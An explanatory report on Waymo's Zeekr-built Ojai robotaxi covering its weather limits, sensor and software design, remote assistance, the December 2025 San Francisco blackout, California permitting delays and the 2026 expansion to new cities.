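Waymo supplements those miles with closed-course tests, where it can make a car lose traction on purpose, and with simulation. For example, it simulated a snow-covered Bourbon Street after New Orleans had a once-in-a-century snowfall. Simulation is a good way to practise rare events if the simulated snow scatters light and reduces grip much as real snow does.

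In July 2025 a Waymo representative said the company had "not yet validated" driverless operation in snow, according to The Denver Gazette (2025). The Verge later reported that Waymo believed its fifth-generation system could handle light snow, while the sixth was meant for severe winter weather. Waymo arrived in Denver in September 2025 to prepare, but Westword reported that the city then had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century. Waymo's Sandy Karp responded that the whole fleet benefits from what one vehicle learns, including in Minneapolis snowstorms. The company had started driving in Minneapolis in November with both Jaguars and Zeekr vans (Waymo, 2025).

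In March 2026 Waymo released footage of its cars on winter streets in six places. PhillyVoice described a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow in Philadelphia and harder conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit. The Philadelphia cars still had a person at the wheel. Waymo chose which footage to release, so the clips can show that its cars sometimes managed a slushy street, but not how often a human had to take over, which would be a much better measure of progress.

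The same tests showed that a car might still stop with a snowbank between its door and the pavement, although Waymo said its cars could already detect and steer around snowbanks. This is a small nuisance for most people but a more serious problem for riders who use a cane or a wheelchair. The passenger can press "pull ahead" in the app or ask a support agent to move the car to a clearer spot.

Waymo opened its Denver service to selected members of the public on September 1, 2026 (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). Denver averages about 56 inches (142 centimetres) of snow a year, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. Nashville, the coldest city Waymo had served until then, gets less than five inches. Waymo did not say whether its Denver cars would drive in snow, but it has said they are designed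 to stop safely when conditions deteriorate.

As of early December, there seem to be no public reports of an Ojai carrying passengers through a snowstorm without a human driver. Waymo said in May that the new system would let it serve cities with "even snowier conditions", which could be true even if the service shut down whenever it snowed hard. Such a service would still run on most days in Denver, but riders would lose it on some of the worst days of winter, the season when Waymo has argued people most need reliable transport.

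Waymo has paused its service several times because of heavy rain. In May 2026 an empty Waymo car got stuck when a downpour flooded streets in Atlanta, and the company paused rides there and in Texas, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on November 18 because of heavy rain and flooding. Five days later it paused service there again ahead of a storm and the year's highest tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

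Those pauses applied to the whole service, so they are weak evidence about the Ojai. San Francisco officials had also asked people to avoid unnecessary travel before the second Bay Area pause, which would have been a good reason to stop even if the cars could have coped. Flooding is still a hard problem for these sensors, and it has led to a software recall. Cameras, lidar and radar may all detect water across the road, but none of them reliably shows whether it is five centimetres deep or fifty.

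### Would cameras be enough?

Tesla, Waymo's best-known American rival, relies on cameras for its robotaxis and doesn't use lidar. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive with their eyes and brains on roads designed for human vision, so good cameras and a good enough neural network should be able to do the same. Tesla began dropping radar from its mass-market cars in 2021. In August 2025, Musk argued that extra sensors make a car less safe because the software has to choose between them when their readings conflict. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on every car Tesla sells, and those cars can collect driving data for its software.

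Waymo replies that no single type of sensor gives enough detail in all conditions. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, defended lidar and radar as important to safety "under all conditions". These sensors are useful in clear weather as well as in fog and snow. On a clear night, for example, lidar measures distances that a camera system has to estimate.

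Musk's comparison with human eyes shows that driving by vision is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular set of cameras and software can do it safely enough with nobody ready to take over. Human drivers also crash in fog and glare, and a robotaxi company is trying to do better.

The argument about disagreement has some force, because software that trusts a false radar echo may brake hard for no reason. But removing the radar also removes a warning that the cameras might be wrong, and a car that receives such a warning can at least slow down while it gathers more data. The better argument for fewer sensors is that each one adds cost and can fail. Waymo evidently accepts this in part, since it removed more than half of its cameras but kept most of the lidars and all the radars. It also points out that lidar has become much cheaper over the past five years, which weakens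 the case for leaving it out.

The largest body of evidence from 2026 favours Waymo's approach. Over 270 million driverless miles to the end of June, Waymo reported 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than its benchmark for human drivers. This suggests that its combination of sensors, software and operating limits works well. It does not settle the dispute, because Waymo's maps, software and choice of roads also differ from Tesla's, so the benefit of lidar or radar cannot be isolated. Most of the miles must come from the older sensors, since the Ojai had been driving without a human for less than five months of that period. The miles were also driven in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, where snow is rare or absent.

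Some evidence suggests that cameras alone are not enough in poor visibility. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's supervised driving software after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Four crashes are too few to establish a rate, and a human was supposed to be supervising each car. Still, radar could have provided a second measurement in these conditions, as could lidar in glare.

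## How does the software decide what to do?

The Ojai's software turns readings from 23 sensors into steering, braking and acceleration, and revises its decision many times a second. For most of the history of self-driving cars, engineers divided this work among separate programs that ran in sequence. Waymo has since merged many of these programs, but the old steps are still the easiest way to follow what the van does.

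### From sensor readings to the brakes

The software first works out where the van is. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres among tall buildings, enough to mistake one lane for another, so the software matches what the sensors detect against a stored high-definition map. It then looks for objects, decides what each one is, and estimates its position and speed. It uses these estimates to predict where other road users will go over the next several seconds, and plans a trajectory, which is a path and the speed at each point along it. Finally, it converts the trajectory into commands for the steering, motor and brakes.

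*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) calls this the classical design. It lets engineers trace a fault to one part and replace only that part. But hand-written rules can't cover every unusual event on the road, and an error in one part affects the parts that follow. If the detection software discards a cyclist as noise, the planning software can't plan a path around them.

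Waymo treats the map as one more input to weigh against the sensor data. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares the map to a memory that is most useful in poor visibility and at complicated junctions. Because the map already shows the permanent layout, the van's computer can focus on whatever has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

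### An unprotected left turn

At a green light with no arrow, a driver turning left has to give way to oncoming traffic and to people crossing the side street. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo research report, shows how a neural network can approach this kind of problem. The network receives a description of the scene rather than camera images: the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and the position, speed and size of nearby road users over the past five seconds.

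From this, the model predicts the next 11 seconds of movement for up to eight road users together. It works much like a language model, but predicts each road user's next small movement instead of the next word. Each prediction depends on everyone's earlier movements, so if an oncoming car starts to brake, the predictions for the others can change too.

Suppose an Ojai is waiting in the middle of the junction and must travel 20 metres to clear the oncoming lanes. Accelerating gently, at two metres per second every second, it needs about 4.5 seconds. One oncoming car is 60 metres away and another is 150, both doing 15 metres a second (34 miles an hour), so they will arrive in four and ten seconds. If the van goes now, the first car will reach it before it has cleared the lanes. If it waits for that car to pass, it has nearly six seconds before the second arrives, which is enough time to cross.

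A pedestrian may also be walking towards the kerb of the side street. If they step out, the van must stop short of the crossing with its rear end in the path of the second car. The gap is long enough for the turn only if the pedestrian waits, so the software has to consider the car and the pedestrian together.

To test driving in simulation, Baniodeh and colleagues adapted the model to follow a route and had it generate 128 possible plans for the vehicle at each step. They gave each plan *y* a score:

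score(*y*) = average distance from *y* to all the plans − α × (progress of *y* − average progress)

The software selects the plan with the lowest score. The first term favours a plan that resembles the others, which makes the choice a kind of vote. The second rewards getting further along the route, and α sets how assertive the vehicle is. The simulated vehicle carries out only the first tenth of a second of the selected plan, then the process repeats. In that time the oncoming car moves 1.5 metres. If the pedestrian stops at the kerb to look at a phone, the plans can shift almost immediately towards going.

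Voting deals poorly with unlikely dangers. If only five of the 128 plans stop for the pedestrian, this rule will probably favour going. Voting on plans is a research method, and Waymo has not said that its taxis choose their paths this way, but any system that learns from typical driving has some version of the problem. Waymo addresses it with a separate program in the vehicle that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

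### One large model and the small ones it trains

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the design that has replaced the chain of programs. The design centres on the Waymo Foundation Model, a large neural network with two parts that take in information at different speeds. The fast part, the Sensor Fusion Encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time so the vehicle can react quickly. The slower part, a vision-language model, relates images to concepts people express in words. Waymo trained it with Google's Gemini and then on its own driving data.

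The slower part handles situations that need some understanding of the world. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the next lane is clear, a system that looks only for free space might drive past. The vision-language model can recognise the fire and prompt the Driver to turn around or take another route. It might also help interpret a police officer's hand signals. Waymo says such models are too slow, and their spatial reasoning too poor, to control the car directly, so they give the Driver hints instead.

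A third component, the World Decoder, uses both streams to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories. The components pass each other embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns, along with plainer descriptions of objects and lanes. Engineers can train all the components together, so a bad trajectory leads to corrections throughout the network, including in how it processes sensor data. The plainer descriptions give the checking program definite information to check.

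The full model is too big to run in a car. Waymo adapts it into large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour, a technique called distillation. One student drives, another runs simulations, and a third, the Critic, checks driving records for mistakes.

The scaling report offers some evidence that small models suit this work. Its researchers trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. As the researchers used more computing power, the prediction error fell roughly along a curve of the form

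L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where C is the computing used in training, b is negative, and L∞ is the error that remains however large C becomes. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44. With ten times the computing, then, a developer should make the model about 4.3 times as large and use about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which is convenient for a computer that has to fit in a van and run off its battery.

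Larger models also failed less often when they drove in simulation. This matters more than a lower prediction error, because a model can predict recorded traffic well and still drive badly. However, the researchers counted a failure when the model caused a collision or when it travelled much further, or less far, than the human driver had. The score therefore partly measures how closely the model matches Waymo's safety drivers. The gains also levelled off somewhat at the largest sizes, possibly because the model received only a limited description of each scene.

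Waymo describes the checking program as independent, but its 2025 account suggests the separation is incomplete, because the World Decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for checking them. The program could still catch many bad plans, such as one that passes too close to a parked car. It would be less likely to catch errors involving an object that the rest of the system had missed or misidentified.

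### One network from cameras to steering?

The main alternative is an end-to-end system, in which a single neural network learns to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Tesla's is the best-known example. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network in 2024. Developers usually first train the network to imitate good human drivers. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and penalises bad ones, to improve how it handles rare and dangerous situations.

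The argument for an end-to-end network is that it can learn which details matter. In the classical chain, engineers decide what to pass from detection to planning, and they may leave out the slight turn of the head that shows a pedestrian is about to cross. An end-to-end network can learn to use that clue without engineers specifying it. It also improves as a company collects more driving data, and its driving may feel natural to passengers because it picks up the habits of human drivers.

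Waymo objects that it is hard to tell why such a network made a particular choice, or to check the steps that led to it. Its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that a car has no refresh button (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). A van that has pulled out in front of a lorry can't retry the decision the way a chatbot's user can ask a question again.

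The two camps disagree less than their arguments suggest. Nebot and Berrio Perez count as end-to-end learning a design in which engineers train connected modules together, which nearly describes Waymo's own model. Waymo objects to a system with nothing inside that an engineer or another program can inspect. That objection seems sensible for a taxi with no driver. Nebot and Berrio Perez are enthusiastic about end-to-end driving, but much of the commercial growth they describe is in cars whose owners must act as an additional safety check by watching the road and taking over when needed.

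### Practising in generated scenes

Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, but some dangerous events are so rare that the fleet seldom encounters them. Simulation can produce these events on demand. The simplest kind replays a recorded drive, so the car behind carries on as it did in the recording even if the simulated van brakes. In a closed-loop simulation, other road users react to the van, so the software can learn the effects of its own actions.

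In February 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates such scenes. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned how the world looks and moves from a huge, varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings that match the pictures. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex, and light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

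Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, rearrange the road and the traffic, or send the vehicle along a different route from the one it took. Changing the route lets them test whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. Older methods that reconstruct a recorded scene fail when the new route strays too far from what the cameras recorded, whereas the World Model generates the missing parts. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the sensor data, including lidar, that a Waymo vehicle would have recorded.

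Because the simulated streets are invented, they can look convincing but have unrealistic road grip or drivers who react as no real driver would. Waymo mentions camera and lidar output but not radar, the sensor the Ojai depends on most in heavy rain. Generating a hazard also doesn't mean the Driver has learned to handle it. Waymo's February examples included a flooded cul-de-sac, and three months later the Atlanta flood trapped one of its cars.

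Waymo trains the Driver in simulation by reinforcement learning, with the Critic scoring its driving. The Critic also flags poor driving on real roads. Waymo then generates better alternatives, retrains the Driver on them and tests the result in simulation before release. This makes good use of a large fleet, but the Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from the same Foundation Model. If that model gets something wrong, the Simulator may leave it out of the tests and the Critic may not detect it. Human review and driving on real roads are the best protection against these shared errors.

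### Moving the software into a different van

Most of the Driver's experience comes from Jaguars. The Ojai differs in size, weight and brakes, and it has fewer cameras, with a different view of the street. A pedestrian may therefore appear in a different part of the camera image, and braking that stopped a Jaguar smoothly may be slightly wrong for the van.

Researchers outside Waymo have studied both halves of this problem. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes a simulation in which six cameras on an SUV and six on a subcompact recorded the same scenes at the same moments, so any difference in detection would come from the viewpoint alone. The researchers simulated the data because they could find no dataset recorded from two types of vehicle at once. They kept the number of cameras and their optics the same, so Waymo's change is considerably bigger.

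The other half is how the vehicle moves. *MVAdapt* (2026) reports that end-to-end driving models perform much worse in a vehicle with different physical properties, even if the visual task stays the same. A network that learns to produce controls directly from images also learns the handling of the car it trained in. The paper proposes leaving the network's understanding of the scene unchanged and giving the network a description of the new vehicle.

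Waymo's design should make the move from the Jaguar to the Ojai easier. A planning model like the one in the scaling report treats a cyclist 12 metres ahead the same way whichever camera detected them. Much of the retraining could therefore focus on perception, while the Driver keeps what it has learned about cyclists. The embeddings complicate this, because numbers that a network learned from Jaguar sensor data may partly reflect those particular sensors.

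Waymo says it needs far fewer miles to train and validate a new generation because of its experience with earlier hardware. It tests individual components first and then the whole system, on closed courses, in simulation and on public roads. When the Ojai began driverless operation in February 2026, Waymo limited rides to employees and their guests. Waymo is repeating the process with the Hyundai Ioniq 5, which by July was driving itself with a specialist on board, according to Waymo (2026).

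These steps are reasonable, but Waymo's announcements describe the procedure and not the results. They omit how much of the Driver Waymo had to retrain for the Ojai, how often specialists had to take over, and how the van compared with a Jaguar on the same routes. Waymo's decision to remove the specialist shows that the Ojai met the company's internal standard, but the announcements don't show by how much.

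### When the vehicle asks for help

A Waymo vehicle can send a question to a human remote assistance agent when it meets an ambiguous situation, and may do so even when it is confident enough to proceed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that these agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. Software passes each request to an available agent with the right training. The agent might check whether the cabin is clean, answer a question about the street, or suggest a path around an obstacle.

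The vehicle keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an agent's answer, and it can reject that answer. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo described a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that path. The company also said its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. If the connection fails, the vehicle should be able to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

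One tool comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at two miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of traffic. Waymo said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

About 70 agents were on duty at any time that month for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. Only American staff deal with collisions and the police. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a vehicle and an American centre, or 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad, while a complete answer takes seconds.

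*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticised the industry for secrecy because all seven companies it questioned refused to say how often humans help. It found that only Waymo used agents abroad, and that Tesla allowed its staff to drive a car remotely at up to ten miles an hour. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

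Staffing roughly limits how often Waymo's agents can answer. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could give 140 a minute, or one for each vehicle about every 21 minutes. The true rate may be far lower. Waymo says publishing the rate would help competitors, but they would learn little about its engineering from a figure for the whole fleet, while the public would learn a good deal about how independent the cars are.

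The report's argument about slow connections is less convincing. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but another tenth of a second makes little difference to a stationary car already waiting several seconds for advice. A wrong answer is a bigger risk. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo Jaguar in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent an agent a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, but did not crash, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

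That agent was in Novi, Michigan, so keeping all the work in America would not have prevented the mistake. The incident also shows a limit on the vehicle's ability to reject advice. It can refuse a path where it detects a cyclist, but it has little basis for overruling a human on something it was unsure about. It would have been safer to wait until the bus retracted its stop arms, whatever the agent said.

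### The San Francisco power cut

Seventy agents can support thousands of vehicles as long as few of the vehicles need help at the same time. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) traced these requests to the company's early days, when its fleet was small enough for the extra caution to be practical.

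Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that the arrangement worked for several hours without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

A small excess of requests can cause this. The 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If 150 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour 300 vehicles are waiting. The last of them will wait more than two minutes, probably with a line of cars behind it.

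Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that must be a count of stops, since there were only 829 cars. Waymo said the total also included stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The remaining stops are consistent with the city's figure of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

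The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm, because a single car in the wrong place can cause a lot of it. According to the Authority, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one caller waited 53 minutes. Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 but would not say how many agents it had for each vehicle.

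Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. An agent can give every car a correct answer without clearing the jam.

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests for help at dark traffic signals, and it can mark a whole district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The company described the change as an update for the entire fleet, and the Ojai began driving without a human driver about two months after the power cut. These measures address the cause of the December backlog, but marking a blackout would not help with other hazards. For example, an earthquake could leave hundreds of vehicles needing help to determine whether a cracked road or damaged bridge is safe to cross.

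## How did the Ojai get from testing to paid rides, and who objected?

The Ojai had been carrying Waymo employees without a human driver for about six months by the time Waymo could charge for rides in it in California. Two state agencies must approve a driverless taxi before it can take paying passengers there, and the second took far longer with the Ojai than with Waymo's two previous requests.

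### Two agencies in California, one statement in Arizona

A company first applies to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The application must describe the conditions in which the vehicles are designed to drive themselves, called the operational design domain. If the DMV is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk of death or injury, it issues a deployment permit. The company needs further approval before expanding into new territory, and the DMV can tighten the permit later. On November 11, 2026, it added a restriction on freeway driving to Waymo's permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

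The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether Waymo may charge passengers. It has this job because it licenses the state's charter carriers and counts robotaxi companies among them. It leaves road safety to the DMV and mainly asks for a DMV permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan. The plan has to explain how riders will find the right car and reach a human during the trip, and what the company will do about a hostile person inside or outside the vehicle.

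The California Public Utilities Commission lets companies carry passengers for free under a separate pilot programme. Waymo joined the driverless part of it in November 2022, on condition that it not charge for rides in test vehicles, according to the Commission's *CPUC Approves New Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Service Under Pilot Program* (2022). Nine months later, Waymo won permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County.

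The Commission itself had to decide on that first permission. For later changes that materially affect the safety plan, a company files a shorter request called a Tier 2 advice letter. Staff can approve it on their own, but only where the Commission has already settled the policy and they "need only determine as a technical matter" whether the request fits. Waymo used this route for the Ojai, which mattered a good deal to the objectors.

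Arizona requires much less. Under a 2021 law, a company that wants to run vehicles without drivers must give the state a written statement that the vehicles can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails, along with a plan for how police should deal with them. To charge fares, it also needs a ride-hailing permit of the kind Uber holds, and Waymo has had one since 2018. Arizona has no equivalent of California's second review, so Waymo did not have to wait for a similar decision in Phoenix.

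### Nine months from permit to fare

The DMV approved the Ojai on November 21, 2025, along with a large expansion of the area where Waymo could run driverless vehicles. Waymo sent its request to the California Public Utilities Commission on January 28, 2026, and staff approved it on August 14. The Commission's dates for all four of Waymo's requests show that the timing of this one was unusual.

| What Waymo asked for | DMV approval | Filed with the Commission | Approved | Days from filing |
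|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paid driverless service, San Francisco area | Before filing | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| The Ojai, more of Northern and Southern California | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

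Waymo caused some of the delay. It had filed within nine days of the DMV's decision in both 2024 and 2025, but this time it took 68 days. The San Francisco power cut happened in the middle of that period and may have given the company reason to revise its safety plan.

Most of the delay came afterwards. Newmobility.news' *Waymo starts free ride-hailing with new Ojai robotaxi* (2026) reported in early June that a decision was due by June 27. That date passed, and staff suspended the request through September 25, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026). They approved it six weeks before the suspension was due to end.

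On May 1 staff had asked Waymo for more information on how it keeps children from riding alone and how it protects riders when something disrupts the whole service. Waymo answered two weeks later. It described age checks when a customer opens an account (California account holders must be at least 18), how it detects a lone child in the vehicle, and penalties for adults who break the rule. For disruptions, it described its incident teams and how it keeps riders informed. Staff then allowed ten days for protests, received none, and took another eleven weeks to decide.

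Both questions applied as much to Waymo's Jaguars as to the Ojai. A 14-year-old could get into either vehicle, and most of the cars blocking San Francisco's intersections in December were Jaguars. The Ojai was delayed because Waymo had included it in the same letter as an expansion across 18 counties. A separate request to use the Ojai where Waymo already operated might have been approved faster, although staff could have raised the same questions.

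### Why the first rides were free

Waymo announced on May 28 that it would open Ojai rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix to selected members of the public, who could volunteer through its Trusted Tester programme. Reports differ by a few days on when the first of them rode, with some dating it to the same week and others to June. The rides were free.

In California, Waymo had to offer Ojai rides for free because the Commission had not yet approved the van for paid driverless service. A San Francisco rider in July might therefore pay for a trip in a Jaguar and get the same trip free in an Ojai. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) called this "a regulatory quirk" and said it could last until the end of September or beyond.

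The rides were also free in Phoenix, where California's regulators have no authority, so Waymo's missing permission to charge in California can't be the whole explanation. Newmobility.news went a little too far in June when it attributed the free rides to that alone. Waymo said at the time that it was offering free rides while it collected "valuable feedback on this novel experience", which is believable for a new vehicle with an unfamiliar cabin. Even with permission to charge, it probably would have given away some rides for at least a few weeks. It may also have preferred running one trial in three cities to explaining to Phoenix riders why they alone had to pay.

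Staff approved the request on Friday, August 14, and Waymo opened the Ojai to every rider in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on August 19 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). The timing suggests that Waymo was waiting for California's approval before opening the van to everyone in all three cities. If it had only been waiting for feedback, it could have started in Phoenix, which is in Arizona. Riders could not ask for an Ojai, so they ordered a Waymo as usual and took whichever vehicle came.

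### San Diego, Denver and Las Vegas

Waymo usually opens a city to its employees first, then to people from a waiting list, and finally to anyone with the app. Press reports often treat the last two stages as one, which causes most of the confusion over where the company operates.

In July, Waymo said it would soon remove the human specialists from its vehicles in San Diego, Denver, Las Vegas and Tampa, with only employees riding at first. The first public riders in San Diego, Denver and Tampa boarded at the start of September. In *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), Waymo asked people to sign up and wait for a notification, and said it was still working toward opening to everyone. Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* reported that Denver and San Diego were getting the Zeekr-built van, but also said, prematurely, that anyone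 could now hail a ride.

San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio reached that point on October 14. San Diego had spent about six weeks at the waiting-list stage, while Dallas and Houston, which started in February, had each spent more than five months. At the end of October, Waymo extended its San Diego area north to La Jolla.

Las Vegas followed on September 14, as Waymo's first service in Nevada. In *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, Herger (2026) described it as the first fleet made up mainly of Ojais. That seems inconsistent with San Diego's all-Ojai fleet two weeks earlier, unless Herger was excluding cities with a waiting list. The service began around the Strip, between Boulder Junction and Sahara Avenue. By October 21 it covered 24 square miles (62 square kilometres), and Waymo had started taking some riders to and from the airport.

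By autumn, the Ojai was carrying the public in six metropolitan areas. On October 6, Waymo announced a new version with a silver exterior, soft leatherette seats, carpet, rear armrests and a wireless phone charger. It planned to introduce this version in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas within weeks. As of late October, Waymo had not announced an opening in Sacramento, the other new Californian market that the Commission approved in August.

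### Thirteen, fourteen or fifteen cities?

Press reports between September and November gave three figures for the size of Waymo's network, which can all be right because the network was growing. Quartz (2026), relying on The Denver Gazette, listed 11 cities in July: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio and San Francisco. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 at the start of September, the number Waymo used. Las Vegas raised it to 15 two weeks later, and Potter gave that number in mid-November.

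The lower figure is the newest, or nearly the newest. On November 17, Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave the number of operating areas as 13. This most likely counts only places where anyone can hail a ride, which would remove Denver and Las Vegas from the 15. Waymo had not announced that it was open to everyone in Denver. Most reports described the September launch in Las Vegas as open to the general public, but Waymo wrote in October of gradually welcoming more airport riders "before opening to everyone".

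Herger's total of 16, published on the day Las Vegas opened, does not match any of these figures. Herger may have counted part of a large service area, such as San José, as a separate place. For most purposes, 15 is the best answer because it includes every metropolitan area where the public was riding without a driver in mid-November.

### How many Ojais are there?

The number of Ojais depends on whether you count the vans that have arrived in Los Angeles, those Waymo has finished fitting out, or those that have started carrying passengers. These counts differed widely in the summer of 2026.

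Waymo had just over 100 Ojais in late May and more than 300 carrying early-access riders by early August, according to newmobility.news, out of the 3,200 or more that had arrived. It is less clear where the rest were. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo imports more than 3,200 Zeekr-built Ojai robo-taxis* mentions over 500 at the Mesa plant in August, while Gizmodo, citing Electrek, reported more than 600 finished vans parked outside it, apparently ready to go. The two figures almost certainly cover mostly the same vans, so adding them would double-count.

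| Ojais in August 2026 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Imported since 2024 | 3,200 or more |
| In service | 300 |
| Finished and waiting outside the Mesa plant | 500 to 600 |
| Everything else | 2,300 to 2,400 |

The last row, which comes from subtraction, must include vans waiting for their sensors or partway through installation, test vehicles, and vans already sent to San Diego, Denver and Las Vegas for the September launches. The public figures do not separate these groups. A few hundred finished vans in a car park would suggest that the plant was finishing vans faster than Waymo's permits or depots allowed it to use them, while two thousand vans without sensors would suggest that the plant itself was the bottleneck.

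Waymo added about 200 Ojais to its service in the ten weeks between late May and early August, or about 20 a week. At that pace, it would need almost three years to put the remaining 2,900 on the road. It presumably planned to speed up, since it had little reason to hurry while it could not charge for rides in the van in its home state.

Zeekr shipped about 360 vans a month in the first seven months of the year. At that rate, total imports would reach roughly 5,000 by the end of December. A change in the rules on Chinese vehicles could raise that total by speeding up shipments or lower it by stopping them.

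Most people who hail a Waymo still get a Jaguar. The company's American fleet had about 4,000 robotaxis of both generations in May, according to US safety filings cited in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Alvarez, 2026). Subtracting the hundred or so Ojais leaves about 3,900 Jaguar I-PACEs, or perhaps 3,700 if the total was rounded up. By that estimate, only about one Waymo in 13 or 14 was an Ojai even in August.

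That proportion has to rise if Waymo is to meet its target, mentioned in Electrek's September article, of a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. A million rides a week is about 143,000 a day. If each vehicle gives 24 rides a day, Waymo needs nearly 6,000 vehicles in service. There are not enough Jaguars to reach that number, and the Hyundai still had a specialist on board in July. The extra 2,000 or so vehicles would therefore have to be Ojais, and Waymo already had more than enough of them in the country.

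### San Diego says no

When Waymo asked the Commission to approve the Ojai and the expansion, 29 organisations and individuals wrote in support. Besides the groups for blind people, they included chambers of commerce, two bicycle coalitions, restaurant and hotel associations, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Two bodies protested, both part of the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), the public agency that runs the region's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis.

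MTS, through its chief executive Sharon Cooney, complained that stalled robotaxis could block streets or trolley tracks and disrupt buses, trolleys and transport for disabled passengers, as the San Francisco power cut had shown two months before. It also said that Waymo would hurt the taxi industry and that cities and counties had no say in whether driverless taxis came to them.

Its Taxicab Advisory Committee argued mainly that Waymo would put drivers out of work, hurt small operators and threaten the long-term survival of San Diego's taxi trade. The committee said that taxis there already face more local regulation than Uber and Lyft, and that a driverless service free of local rules would widen the gap. It asked the Commission to refuse Waymo's request.

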